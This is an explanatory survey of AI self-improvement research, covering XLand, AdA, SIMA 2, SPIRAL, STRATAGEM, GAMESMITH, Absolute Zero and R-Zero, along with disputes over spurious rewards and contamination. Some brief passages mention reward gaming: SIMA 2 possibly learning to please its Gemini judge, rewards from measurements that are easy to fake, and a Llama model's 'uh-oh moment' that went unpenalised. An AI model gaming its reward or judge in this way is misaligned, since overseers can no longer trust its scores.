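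The researchers also wrote 42 games by hand. The agent could play Capture the Flag, although none of its 700,000 training games was a version of it. In another game, the target was on an upper floor with no ramp, a situation that the world generator never produces. The agent threw objects around until a slab landed against the ledge, then froze the slab and walked up it. Stooke and colleagues leave open whether it was searching for a ramp or just moving objects around because it had nothing better to try.

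The agent failed at games that required several ramps. It also fell into a chasm with no way out, apparently because every place it had visited in training had an exit. KataGo's trouble with rings had a similar cause.

The best evidence of transfer comes from further training on the hand-written games. On a selection of these games, the agent averaged 39 per cent of the maximum conceivable score before further training and 77 per cent after about 30 minutes of practice on each. A new network given the same practice reached only 9 per cent and scored nothing in most of the games. Training on many XLand games had therefore made other games much quicker to learn, whereas AlphaZero had to start each game with a fresh network.

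### AdA: adapting within a few tries

The 2021 agent needed extra training to improve at a new game. DeepMind's next system, AdA (Adaptive Agent), improves while it plays, with its weights frozen. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (Bauer, Baumli and colleagues, 2023) extended XLand with "production rules", which make objects react with one another. For example, a yellow sphere and a black cube might turn into a purple cube when they come close together. Some or all of the rules can be hidden, so the player has to discover them by experiment, and a wrong combination may destroy an object it needs.

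AdA trained on billions of tasks, with one to six tries at each. Each try lasts between 10 and 40 seconds, after which the world returns to its starting state but AdA keeps its memory. It can therefore benefit from using early tries to find out how the rules work and applying that knowledge in later ones. The method is called meta-reinforcement learning because the slow training of the weights produces a policy that can itself learn quickly, using only its memory.

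Three parts of the design made a large difference:

- **Memory.** AdA uses a transformer, which can look back over thousands of earlier steps. A simpler network that had to compress its past into a running summary could not adapt in these tasks.
- **Choice of tasks.** The training program keeps an archive of tasks on which it estimates that AdA is furthest below its potential, and replaces them as better candidates appear. This worked much better than picking tasks at random.
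- **A teacher.** The largest network, with 265 million parameters in its transformer, did worse than one with 23 million when both trained from scratch. When the small network first acted as its teacher, the large one clearly did better.

Bauer and colleagues compared AdA with people on 30 hand-written tasks that were new to both. The people improved with more tries, and on most tasks AdA improved at least as quickly as they did. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the people, who complained of lag. They solved a few tasks that AdA could not, including one that required using one object as a tool to move another, which is extremely rare in XLand. AdA solved some tasks that the people could not, probably because those tasks required very precise control.

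Performance rose steadily as the researchers enlarged AdA's transformer from 6 million to 265 million parameters or lengthened its memory. The gains were greatest on harder tasks and when AdA had more tries. Agents trained on a pool of 25 billion tasks did better than those limited to 200 million, and larger networks benefited most from the added variety. But simple worlds, such as ones with flat ground, limited how much a larger network could gain.

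### Breadth inside a designed space

AdA can learn rules that it wasn't told, but it cannot add new kinds of rule to XLand. People wrote the physics, the shapes, the goal language and the set of actions, and training changed none of them. No XLand game can require an agent to read a sentence or add two numbers. Researchers made the biggest extension to XLand when they added production rules in the second version.

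The researchers also decided when to change the training method, for example by switching to the ordinary score after two generations. AdA does not carry what it learns during one task into the next, because the program clears its memory between tasks. Within a task, a version of AdA trained on up to six tries stopped improving after about 13. A version trained on up to 24 tries, with a longer memory, kept improving over more tries.

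Stooke and colleagues call their process potentially open-ended, limited only by the network and by what the environment can express. The environment is the more important limit here. XLand will not run out of games, but an observer who had learned how the generator works would find later random games no harder to predict than earlier ones, as with the noise on the television set. Choosing harder games as the agent improves can keep the process surprising for longer, but only until the agent has mastered the hardest games the generator can make.

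XLand shows that a loop can produce considerable breadth without human examples. Its agents could follow goals they had never seen and explore worlds they had never visited, and AdA learned how to experiment. But people had designed the space of worlds and goals so that small changes to either usually make only a small difference to the challenge. XLand doesn't show whether the same method would work across tasks as different as chemistry and conversation, which may have no similar path of small steps between them.

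### SIMA 2: practice in worlds made by another model

Instead of building the space by hand, researchers can have other AI models supply the worlds, tasks and scores. Google DeepMind tried this with SIMA 2, an agent that plays 3D video games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse (Bolton, Lerchner and colleagues, 2025, *SIMA 2*). They built it from Gemini Flash-Lite, a small version of Google's language model that also processes images. They trained it mostly on recordings of people playing, and then by reinforcement learning on tasks mostly suggested by people.

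After that, SIMA 2 practised alone in ASKA, a Viking survival game absent from its earlier training. One Gemini model proposed tasks that looked achievable, SIMA 2 attempted them, and another Gemini model scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100. The researchers then trained SIMA 2 on these scored attempts. On a fixed set of tasks, SIMA 2 scored above the pass mark of 50 on less than a quarter at the start and on all of them by the end. Its average score also overtook that of experienced human players.

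The same Gemini judge scored both the training and this test, so SIMA 2 could have learned partly how to get high scores from that judge. Progress in the game is a better check. When people instructed the agent to work through ASKA's sequence of tools and buildings, the version that had practised got much further than the original and built a shelter within an hour.

The researchers next replaced the game with Genie 3, a world model, which is a network that generates what an agent would see after each action. According to Ball and Spencer's *Genie 3* (2025), it turns a text prompt into a world one can move around in, at 24 frames a second, and keeps that world consistent for several minutes. SIMA 2 practised in city scenes, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. It improved on nearly all of these tasks, and on most of the tests in natural landscapes, such as finding a red mushroom.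 The tasks mainly involved getting to a place, so the improvements show transfer to new scenery more than to new kinds of activity.

This arrangement needs no tile set or formal goal language, because a prompt can describe any scene and a task can be any sentence. But it relies heavily on what Gemini learned before the loop began. SIMA 2 can follow instructions in French or in emojis, although its gameplay training was in English. SIMA 1, its predecessor, learned language only from descriptions of gameplay. Of 50 kinds of Minecraft task that neither agent had trained on, SIMA 1 managed two and SIMA 2 managed 26. Gemini probably explains much of the gap, though the agents' training also differed.

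Pretraining alone was not enough to play the games well. Without gameplay training, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded at only 3.2 per cent of tasks in the training games, and the larger Gemini Pro at 7 per cent. Gameplay training also weakened some of SIMA 2's other abilities. Its scores were 8 per cent lower than the original Gemini model's on a coding test, 15 per cent lower on a mathematics test and 20 per cent lower on a science test. A loop that adds skills in one area can therefore make a system worse in others, unless its training also preserves those other skills.

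### The bet on experience

*Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) is by David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning. They credit human data with giving language models their breadth, but expect superhuman agents to learn mainly from experience. They want agents to learn continuously over long periods and to take their rewards from measurable effects in the world. For instance, an agent helping someone get fit might learn from the person's heart rate and sleep, so that no human has to rate its advice.

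Silver and Sutton acknowledge that game-playing agents never progressed from closed problems with one exact reward to the open-ended problems of ordinary life. Their proposal partly addresses this, since the world can supply many kinds of reward. But someone still has to choose which measurements matter, and it is much easier to produce a false reading on a heart-rate monitor than a false win under the rules of Go.

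Silver has since founded a company, Ineffable Intelligence, to pursue this route. Computer Weekly's *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power* (2026) calls it an "anti-LLM" developer, one that rejects large language models as the way forward, and reports that it wants to build "superlearners" by reinforcement learning. Investors valued it at $5 billion by September 2026, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). Its recruits that month included Wojciech Czarnecki, who had worked on XLand.

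The money and the recruits show that experienced people take the idea seriously, but not that it works. To show that, the company would need an agent that became competent at many unrelated kinds of task through its own practice, including tasks its designers had not prepared for. The XLand and AdA agents did this only within one simulator, and SIMA 2 started from a language model.

### Sutton's doubt about simulators

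Sutton doubts that a simulator can provide the experience such an agent needs. He and Khurram Javed argue for the "big world hypothesis", that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it, partly because it contains all the other agents. An agent cannot perceive everything that matters or store the best action for every situation, so it has to approximate. The best approximation depends on where the agent is and what is happening there, so the agent has to keep learning while it works. A simulator or synthetic dataset is also far smaller than the world, and will leave out things the agent later needs.

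Bigger computers may not remove the problem. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) treats an agent as a computation running inside the larger computation that makes up its world, so the agent remains a part of that world however powerful it becomes.

The XLand agent that fell into the chasm is a small example of Sutton's point, because its simulator had no inescapable places. But an incomplete simulator can still be useful. Bauer and colleagues point to OpenAI's robot hand, which learned to handle a Rubik's cube through an automatic curriculum in simulation and then handled a real one. Its designers knew the task and could vary the physical properties that were likely to matter. If a system is meant to keep taking on new kinds of task, nobody can know in advance what its simulator should include.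 A learned world model such as Genie 3 can generate far more than a designer could write by hand, but it may still be wrong about situations it has not learned to represent.

Learning directly from the world would avoid these errors, but it is slow. AdA's main training run took 100 billion steps, or more than 400 years of play at its rate of 7.5 steps a second. Many machines could share the work, or an agent could start from a pretrained model and need less practice. Using a pretrained model would bring back the dependence on human data that Silver hopes to leave behind.

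## SPIRAL: language models that reason better after playing simple games

Researchers could test XLand's agents only inside the simulator, but they can test a language model on many subjects and so check directly whether practice at a narrow game improves anything else. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) had small language models play noughts and crosses, a three-card poker game and a trading game against themselves. They then tested the models on mathematics and science questions that were not part of this training. The average score of one model, Qwen3-4B-Base, rose from 34.0 to 44.5 per cent.

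### How the training works

Qwen3-4B-Base is a base model from Alibaba, which means it has learned to predict text but has had no further training to follow instructions. In SPIRAL, the same network plays both sides of every game. A prompt gives it the rules, the current position and its role. It writes out its reasoning and then a move, and a program updates the game. The only reward is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss, so the reasoning itself is not scored.

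The optimiser then makes each response the model wrote during the game more or less likely, in proportion to a number called the advantage. In many games, one player starts with an edge. In noughts and crosses, for example, the player who moves first wins more often. If the advantage were simply the reward, the optimiser would therefore tend to reinforce mediocre play by the first player and discourage good play by the second.

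Liu and colleagues therefore keep a separate baseline b for each seat in each game, which is a running average of the rewards R that the seat has earned. After every game they calculate

b ← 0.95b + 0.05R, and then A = R − b.

Suppose the first player has been winning 60 per cent of games and losing the rest, so its baseline is 0.20 and the second player's is −0.20. If the first player wins again, its baseline rises to 0.24 and the win counts for 0.76. If the second player wins, its baseline rises to −0.14 and the win counts for 1.14, so the less expected result has a larger effect on training.

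Without these baselines, the model's written reasoning shrank within the first 200 updates from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, until it answered with only a move such as "bet". Its mathematics score fell from 35 to 12 per cent. Liu and colleagues attribute the collapse to noisy updates that pushed the model into a degenerate habit it could not recover from. The game's rules provided a reliable check throughout, but that was not enough to keep the model improving.

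The main run made 400 updates and took about 25 hours on eight H100 graphics processors. The model's average win rate at the games against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rose from 18 to 47 per cent. On larger versions it had not practised, such as noughts and crosses on a 5-by-5 board, its win rate rose from 11 to 36 per cent.

### A hand of Kuhn poker

Kuhn poker uses only a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each player puts one chip in the pot and receives one card, and the third card stays face down. A player can bet one more chip. The other player can then fold, losing the chip already in the pot, or call by matching the bet, in which case the higher card wins.

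Suppose the model holds the Jack and its opponent bets. Folding loses one chip. Calling can never win, so its expected value is 0 × 2 − 1 × 2 = −2 chips, and the model should fold. Liu and colleagues give an example of the model making this calculation.

The Queen is harder to play, because the opponent might have the King or be bluffing with the Jack. If p is the probability of a bluff, calling is worth 2p − 2(1 − p), or 4p − 2. Folding is still worth −1, so calling is better whenever p is above one quarter.

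Suppose the model is given a problem about an exam that awards 6 points for a right answer, 1.5 for a blank and 0 for a wrong answer. Each question has five options, and the task is to find how many a student must rule out before guessing scores better on average than leaving a blank. A guess with probability p of being right earns an average of 6p points, so p must again be above one quarter. Ruling out one option raises p only to one quarter, so the student has to rule out two, which raises it to one third. A model that has learned to list its choices and compare their average results can use the same method here, although the problem has nothing to do with cards.

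To see whether this happens, Liu and colleagues had another language model, GPT-4.1, label the reasoning in 290 poker games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, expected-value calculations appeared in 78 per cent of the games but only 28 per cent of the solutions, since few mathematics problems call for them. Working through separate cases was about equally common in both, appearing in 72 per cent of the games and 71 per cent of the solutions.

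These figures show how often a style of reasoning appears, but not whether it caused the higher scores or was even correct. In one of the paper's examples of transfer, the model must average A + BC + DEF over all permutations of six numbers. It finds the average of BC by multiplying the average of B by the average of C, a habit that suits poker but is invalid here because a permutation uses each number only once. If the only numbers were 1 and −1, BC would always be −1, but the product of the two averages would be 0.

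### The scores and the comparisons

Six of the eight benchmarks test mathematics. The other two contain graduate-level science questions and questions from many academic subjects.

| Further training of Qwen3-4B-Base | Average over eight benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 34.0% |
| Poker against a fixed Mistral model | 29.6% |
| Poker against a fixed Gemini model | 33.4% |
| Imitating 25,000 winning games by a larger model | 39.7% |
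| Self-play at poker | 43.4% |
| Self-play at all three games | 44.5% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems | 46.0% |

The advantage over imitation is unlikely to be luck, because it held up when Liu and colleagues repeated the training with three random seeds. Doubling the number of games to imitate made no difference. More surprisingly, a model trained against a fixed Gemini opponent learned to win 62.5 per cent of games, but its reasoning scores did not improve. Liu and colleagues conclude that a fixed opponent lets the model find one weakness to exploit and stop there, whereas a copy of itself keeps getting harder to beat.

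Training on mathematics problems raised the average only 1.5 points more than playing the games did. Playing the games after that training raised it further, to 47.9 per cent, so the two kinds of practice were not entirely interchangeable.

Other models gained less, and some gained very little.

| Model | Before | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
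| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

In *STRATAGEM*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) reran SPIRAL's official code on Qwen3-4B-Base and got less than half the original gain. The average score on the same eight benchmarks rose from about 33.1 to 37.5 per cent. Less computation may be part of the reason, since their training took about 30 GPU-hours and the original took about 200.

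### Teaching or drawing out

Qwen3-4B-Base had been trained on a great deal of mathematics before it played any games. The games might have taught it to reason better, or led it to use abilities it already had but seldom showed. The second explanation became much more plausible in June 2025, the month SPIRAL appeared, when *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported a strange result about reinforcement learning on mathematics.

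They trained an earlier model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on mathematics problems with several kinds of reward and tested it on the standard MATH-500 test. Rewarding correct answers raised its score by 29.1 percentage points. Rewarding only answers that matched a wrong label raised it by 24.1 points, and rewarding answers at random by 21.4. Random rewards contain no information about mathematics, so the model cannot have learned mathematics from them. Llama and OLMo models gained little from random or wrong rewards, or got worse.

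Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's tendency to work through problems by writing Python code, even though it cannot run the code. Its answers were right 60.9 per cent of the time when it did this and 28.0 per cent when it did not. During training with random or wrong rewards, the share of answers containing code rose from 65 to over 90 per cent.

Shao and colleagues attribute the drift to clipping, a part of the optimiser that limits how much one update can change the probability of a piece of text. With a limit of 20 per cent, text with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012, while text with a probability of 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching the limit. Clipping therefore restrains increases in rare text more than in common text, and they argue that this amplifies whatever the model already tends to write.

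Other researchers suspect contamination, meaning that the model's original training data included the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduced the gains and attributed them to contamination. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this dispute, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6 per cent of MATH-500 from the first 60 per cent of each problem, compared with 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. On an uncontaminated benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that contamination explains all the gains, and links them to training that makes the model more certain of its answers. The review also cites work that finds the clipping bias too small to matter, and describes the question as open.

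The same doubts apply to SPIRAL. Its largest gains are on Qwen models, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B also improves when the rewards are wrong. Octothinker, a Llama model with additional mathematical training, gained 8 points from the games, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only 2. This would make sense if the games mostly drew out mathematics the model had already learned, although the two models differ in other ways too.

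Liu and colleagues knew of the random-reward finding and offered their fixed-opponent results as a response. Training against Gemini didn't help, as it should have if any stream of rewards were enough, and training against an opponent that moved at random made the model collapse. These results show that not all game training works. But a game against a random opponent still has a real winner, so the experiment didn't test the effect of giving out rewards at random.

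A closer control would run SPIRAL unchanged except that a coin toss decides who receives the +1. If the mathematics scores still rose, the gain could not have come from rewarding wins. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) gave identical responses and identical random rewards to two versions of OLMo-2 saved at different stages of its original training. The two versions learned different amounts, so the difference must have come from what each had learned before. A similar control for SPIRAL would train a model on the same game records before and after it has been trained on mathematics, to show how much of SPIRAL's gain depends on that earlier training.

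The starting scores also need checking. Qwen3-4B-Base starts at 73.4 per cent on MATH-500 in SPIRAL, 65.8 in STRATAGEM and 56.4 in a third paper, depending on the prompt and settings. A base model can score badly because it does not answer in the expected format, which almost any further training may fix. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared published gains from reinforcement learning with better measurements of the original models. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model when the original has a few worked examples in its prompt. SPIRAL gave the original model such examples on the two general benchmarks but not on the six mathematics benchmarks.

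That third paper, *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (Molfetta, Kwan and colleagues, 2026), contains one of the most useful controls. The researchers trained MuZero-like programs on four board games and turned the programs' searches into written explanations of good moves. Learning from these explanations raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average on six mathematics benchmarks from 24.1 to 36.6 per cent. Learning from the moves of a simple rule-based program raised it to 33.9 per cent, more than three-quarters of that gain. Llama-3.1-8B did not benefit from either. Most of Qwen's gain therefore did not require expert play, and a model's earlier training again made a large difference.

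The evidence suggests that games mainly draw out abilities the models already have, at least in models of this size. The games may also teach something new, since better play and harder opponents raise scores by a few points more than weaker versions of the training do. To separate the two effects, researchers would also have to settle whether reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards adds new abilities at all, which they dispute for mathematics and code as well.

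### Whether more games bring more transfer

If games do teach general reasoning, a wider range of them should teach more of it. SPIRAL gives weak support for this. Training on poker alone brought Qwen3-4B-Base to 43.4 per cent. Training on poker with noughts and crosses brought it to 41.3, and training on all three games brought it to 44.5, only 1.1 points higher than poker alone. Liu and colleagues also report that gains began to level off in longer runs.

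Feng and colleagues think the trouble is that a win earns the same reward however the model reasoned. They name two barriers to transfer. The first, domain specificity, is that a model can win with reasoning that is useless outside the game, such as "King beats Queen". The second, contextual stasis, is that a game's rules and setting stay the same throughout, whereas each step in solving a mathematics problem can create new sub-problems.

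Their method has GPT-4 read the reasoning and give it two scores. The first, φ, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how abstract the reasoning is. The second, ψ, runs from −1 to 1 and measures whether it deepens and adapts from turn to turn. The advantage becomes

A′ = φA + 0.2ψ.

A win with an advantage of 0.8 contributes nothing if the reasoning was entirely about Kings and Queens, because φ is 0. It contributes the full 0.8 if the model listed its cases and compared expected values, because φ is then 1. The average over SPIRAL's eight benchmarks was 43.3 per cent, compared with 37.5 in the rerun of SPIRAL. Without ψ, the average was 40.8.

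This is a real improvement, but it is weaker evidence of what a model can learn from games. GPT-4 is asked whether the reasoning would apply to fields such as mathematics and coding, so the training signal now includes a stronger model's judgment of what will help on the tests, rather than coming only from the games. Variety also didn't matter much more than it did in SPIRAL. Training on all three games beat training on poker alone by 1.4 points, and more than half of that difference came from two extra problems solved on one 30-question competition paper.

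Three games are too few to show a trend, so *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) had language models invent more. One model writes the rules of a new game, and another programs it inside one of three templates based on SPIRAL's three games. The template fixes how the program gives out rewards and hides information. A third model then programs the same rules independently, and the system rejects the game if the two versions ever produce different results. This produced 26 new games, including one in which a player who completes a line loses and a poker game in which the hand closest to a target sum wins.

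Qwen3-4B-Base first learns to imitate games that a larger model, Qwen3-32B, played against itself, and then trains through its own self-play. Its average score on 13 benchmarks rose from 45.5 to 62.5 per cent in the first stage and to 64.9 per cent in the second, so most of the gain came from imitating the larger model. Self-play added 2.4 points for this model and between 0.3 and 2.8 points for three others.

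Li and colleagues varied the number of kinds of game used in the imitation stage while keeping the number of recorded games constant. The average rose from 59.1 per cent with four kinds to 63.5 with 23, with the largest increase between four and eight. With all 29 kinds available, adding recorded games raised the average from 57.0 to 62.3 per cent over roughly the first 1,000 games, after which it stayed flat.

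Variety also made self-play harder to run. SPIRAL's method uses a running average of rewards as the baseline for each seat in each version of a game. With hundreds of versions, the model plays each one only a few times, which leaves little data for each average. The method added just 0.2 points when applied to the larger collection. Li and colleagues got their 2.4 points by estimating each baseline partly from other games with similar rules.

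Games did less well in the comparison with ordinary study material. Training Qwen3-4B-Base to imitate the same teacher on logic puzzles, tracking tasks and competition mathematics brought it to 60.8 per cent, compared with 60.6 for SPIRAL's three games and 62.5 for the larger collection. Mistral-Nemo, a model from another family, did much better with the study material (53.7 per cent) than with games (47.9). An advantage of games is that nobody needs to write answers for them.

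Qwen3-4B-Base scored higher after training on the new games than on SPIRAL's three, mainly because of mathematics, where the lead was 6.1 points. Li and colleagues attribute this to the arithmetic in the new scoring rules, such as adding up cards and taking the remainder after division. If they are right, some of the added transfer came from putting more mathematics into the games. The model that invents the games can change how a player wins, but every game must still involve placing pieces on a grid, betting on cards or trading resources, because those are the templates people wrote.

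## Absolute Zero and R-Zero: language models that set their own problems

The models that invented games for GAMESMITH still had to fit each game into one of three templates. A language model that sets its own problems without templates could in principle practise anything it can describe in words. But a game program always reports a winner, whereas a model that invents a mathematics problem has no such program to check its answer.

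### Revising an answer

In the simplest self-improvement loop, a language model answers an existing question, rereads its answer and tries to correct it. Several early papers reported that this worked well for reasoning problems. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Jie Huang and colleagues, 2023) then showed that some of those experiments had used the correct answer to decide when the model should stop revising. Without that help, GPT-4's score on school mathematics problems fell from 95.5 per cent to 91.5 after one round of revision and 89.0 after two.

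Training has since changed this. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, found the same weakness in Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, whose score on competition mathematics dropped from 52.6 per cent on its first answers to 41.4 on its revised ones. After reinforcement learning that rewarded correct revisions, it scored 60.0 per cent at first and 64.4 after revising. Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, check and correct their work as they reason at length before answering, and today's leading models do this routinely. They learned to do so largely through RLVR, so their ability to tell which revisions were improvements came from training with an outside checker.

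### Absolute Zero: a program interpreter as the checker

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, trained a language model to propose programming problems as well as solve them. Each problem has three parts: a program, an input and the resulting output. For example, a program might add up the squares of the even numbers in a list, so the input [1, 2, 4] gives 20. By hiding one part, the system gets three kinds of task:

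- **Deduction:** given the program and the input, predict the output, 20.
- **Abduction:** given the program and the output, find an input that produces it. Here [2, 4] would do as well as [1, 2, 4].
- **Induction:** given several pairs of inputs and outputs and a short description, write the program. The interpreter tests it on further pairs that the model has not seen.

When the model proposes a deduction or abduction task, it writes only the program and the input. A Python interpreter runs the program to get the output, so the answer key is right even if the model could not have worked it out. The system rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give a different output when run again.

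The same network plays proposer and solver. As solver, it earns 1 for a correct answer. To score a proposal, the system has the solver attempt the task several times and calculates the share of successes, r. The proposer earns

1 − r if r is between 0 and 1, and 0 if r is exactly 0 or 1.

A task that the solver always or never gets right therefore earns nothing. Among the rest, harder tasks earn more.

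Zhao and colleagues started the process with one program that returns its input, and report that the model could have started without it. They then tested the trained models on standard mathematics and programming problems that they had not used in training. Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model specialised in programming, improved from 23.9 to 39.1 per cent in mathematics and from 56.6 to 61.6 per cent in programming. Its average across the two was 50.4 per cent, 1.8 points higher than that of the best earlier model of the same size and family, which had trained on 57,000 problems with known answers.

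The rise in mathematics scores is a striking case of transfer, because the model had practised only on programs. Zhao and colleagues compare it with six models that other researchers had trained on programming problems selected by humans. Those models' mathematics scores rose by only 0.65 points on average. But four of the six started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which already scored 37.0 per cent in mathematics because it had been trained to follow instructions. The other two are a fairer comparison, because they started from the same Coder model as Absolute Zero. They gained 3.6 and 4.6 points, still far less than Absolute Zero's 15.2.

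Larger models gained more. The overall average rose by about 6 points for a Coder model with 3 billion parameters, 10 for the 7-billion version and 13 for the 14-billion version. Llama-3.1-8B gained only 3.2 points, which fits the evidence from SPIRAL that these loops depend heavily on what the model learned beforehand. The Llama version's reasoning also occasionally included a worrying passage, which the researchers call an "uh-oh moment". The reward depended only on the answer and its format, so it did not discourage such passages.

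### R-Zero: a majority vote as the checker

An interpreter can check what a program does, but most questions are not about programs. *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the interpreter with a vote among the model's own answers. One copy of a base model, the Challenger, writes mathematics problems, and another, the Solver, answers them. The Solver attempts each problem ten times, and training treats its most common answer as correct.

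If p is the share of the ten attempts that agree with the label, the Challenger earns

1 − 2|p − ½|,

minus a penalty for repetition equal to the share of the batch that consists of similar questions. Suppose six of the ten answers are 12. Then p is 0.6 and the reward is 0.8. If a quarter of the batch are near-copies of the question, the reward falls to 0.55.

After a few updates to the Challenger, the system generates 8,000 problems and keeps those on which between three and seven of the ten answers agree. The Solver trains on these, receiving a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the label and 0 for any other. The next round begins with the improved Solver.

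The reward is highest when half the answers agree because an even mix of successes and failures produces the strongest training signal. The optimiser compares each attempt with the average for that problem. If all ten attempts succeed or all ten fail, every attempt equals the average and nothing changes. If one succeeds, the average is 0.1, so the success counts for +0.9 and each of the nine failures for −0.1, a total signal of 1.8 regardless of sign. If five succeed, each success counts for +0.5 and each failure for −0.5, a total of 5. In general the signal is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the share of attempts that succeed. This is the variance of the results, and it peaks when p is one half. Huang and colleagues cite a related theoretical result in which the same quantity sets a minimum for the Solver's distance from an ideal policy.

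| Successes in ten attempts | Variance, p(1 − p) | R-Zero's reward for the problem | Absolute Zero's reward for the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.21 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 7 | 0.21 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 9 | 0.09 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero can favour problems that the model solves only one time in ten, because the interpreter guarantees that the one success is real. In R-Zero, a "success" is only agreement with the most common answer. When agreement is very low, the question may be ambiguous or the label wrong, which is another reason R-Zero discards such problems.

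The vote can also mislabel the problems that remain. Suppose the right answer is 12, but the Solver answers 15 six times, 12 three times and 20 once. The label is then 15, so training makes the wrong answer more likely and the right one less likely.

### Rising scores and falling labels

Huang and colleagues tracked Qwen3-4B-Base over four rounds and had two stronger models, GPT-4o and Gemini, estimate how many of R-Zero's labels were correct.

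| Round | Average over seven mathematics tests | Correct labels, according to GPT-4o | Correct labels, according to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6% | – | – |
| 1 | 48.1% | 79% | 71% |
| 2 | 48.4% | 69% | 56% |
| 3 | 49.1% | 63% | 49% |
| 4 | 46.5% | not stated | 42% |

Most of the improvement came in the first round. The problems got harder, as the researchers intended. The Solver from round one got 59 per cent of the first round's problems right but only 47 per cent of the third round's. However, the majority answer was wrong more often on harder problems.

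Bad labels do not fully explain the fall in round four. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, began to decline after the first round, when about 71 per cent of its labels were right, while the 4-billion model was still improving when only half of its labels were right. Huang and colleagues suggest that models also lose variety and amplify their own biases when they train only on their own output. Using one network for both roles made the problem worse. Scores peaked after the first round, and label accuracy fell to 33 per cent by the third.

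The training also improved results outside mathematics, though the size of the gain is uncertain. The abstract of *R-Zero* reports a gain of 7.5 points on general reasoning tests, but this figure matches an average on the project page that includes the mathematics scores. For the three general tests alone, the paper's table shows a rise from 26.3 to 31.2 per cent. The untrained model's score on MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects, also differs between the two sources. It is 37.4 per cent on the project page and 50.6 per cent in the paper's table, a difference larger than either gain.

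R-Zero's only outside inputs are the pretrained model, the reward formulas and a prompt asking for competition mathematics. It may be most useful as preparation for other training. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 51.3 per cent in mathematics when it was trained on human-labelled problems after R-Zero, and 49.0 per cent when it was trained on those problems alone.

### The generation–verification gap

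For a model to learn from its own verdicts, it has to be better at recognising good answers than at producing them. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this idea into something researchers can measure. Let J(f) be the average score of model f's answers. Now have the model judge its own answers, keep the ones it accepts, and call the average score of those J(f accepted). The generation–verification gap is

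gap(f) = J(f accepted) − J(f).

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 40 are right. It accepts 30 of the right answers and 15 of the 60 wrong ones. Of the 45 accepted answers, 67 per cent are right, compared with 40 per cent of all its answers, so the gap is 27 points. If it had accepted 45 wrong answers instead of 15, 30 of the 75 accepted answers would be right. That is 40 per cent again, so the gap would be zero and the model would have nothing to learn from its own judgement.

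The example also shows why such a loop stalls. Suppose training succeeds perfectly, so the model now produces only answers of the kind it accepted, two-thirds of which are right. If its judgement has not changed, it will accept all of them, including the wrong third, and the gap will be zero. In practice the process takes slightly longer because a model's verdicts vary between attempts. When Song and colleagues repeated the loop with Qwen-1.5 models on school mathematics problems, the gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds. Models with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters stalled at about the same rate.

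The initial gap depends on the task. A model that does not know a fact usually cannot recognise the correct answer either. On trivia questions, the gap was therefore below one percentage point for every Qwen-2 model tested, even though the largest answered 41 per cent correctly.

Sudoku should be a much better case, since checking a completed grid is far easier than filling one in. Song and colleagues tested models on 4-by-4 puzzles, and only the largest benefited from judging their own answers. Qwen-2 with 72 billion parameters solved 8.8 per cent of the puzzles, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts added 17 points. Versions with up to 7 billion parameters gained almost nothing, probably because their original training included many worked examples of checking mathematics but few of checking Sudoku. So even where checking is easy in principle, a model may have to learn how to check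 before it can improve itself.

Song and colleagues found that the gap, measured as a share of the room left for improvement, grew with the computation used in pretraining, provided the models were asked for verdicts in a suitable way. Self-improvement of this kind therefore works best for models that are already capable, which is a poor sign for a narrow system that starts with little ability.

### Sharpening

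*Self-Improvement in Language Models*, a theoretical paper by Audrey Huang and colleagues (2024), offers an explanation, called sharpening, for how a model can improve through self-training without receiving new facts. A model spreads its probability over many possible responses, and finding the best of them can take a lot of sampling. Self-training can concentrate the probability on responses that the model already rates highly, so it produces them on the first attempt.

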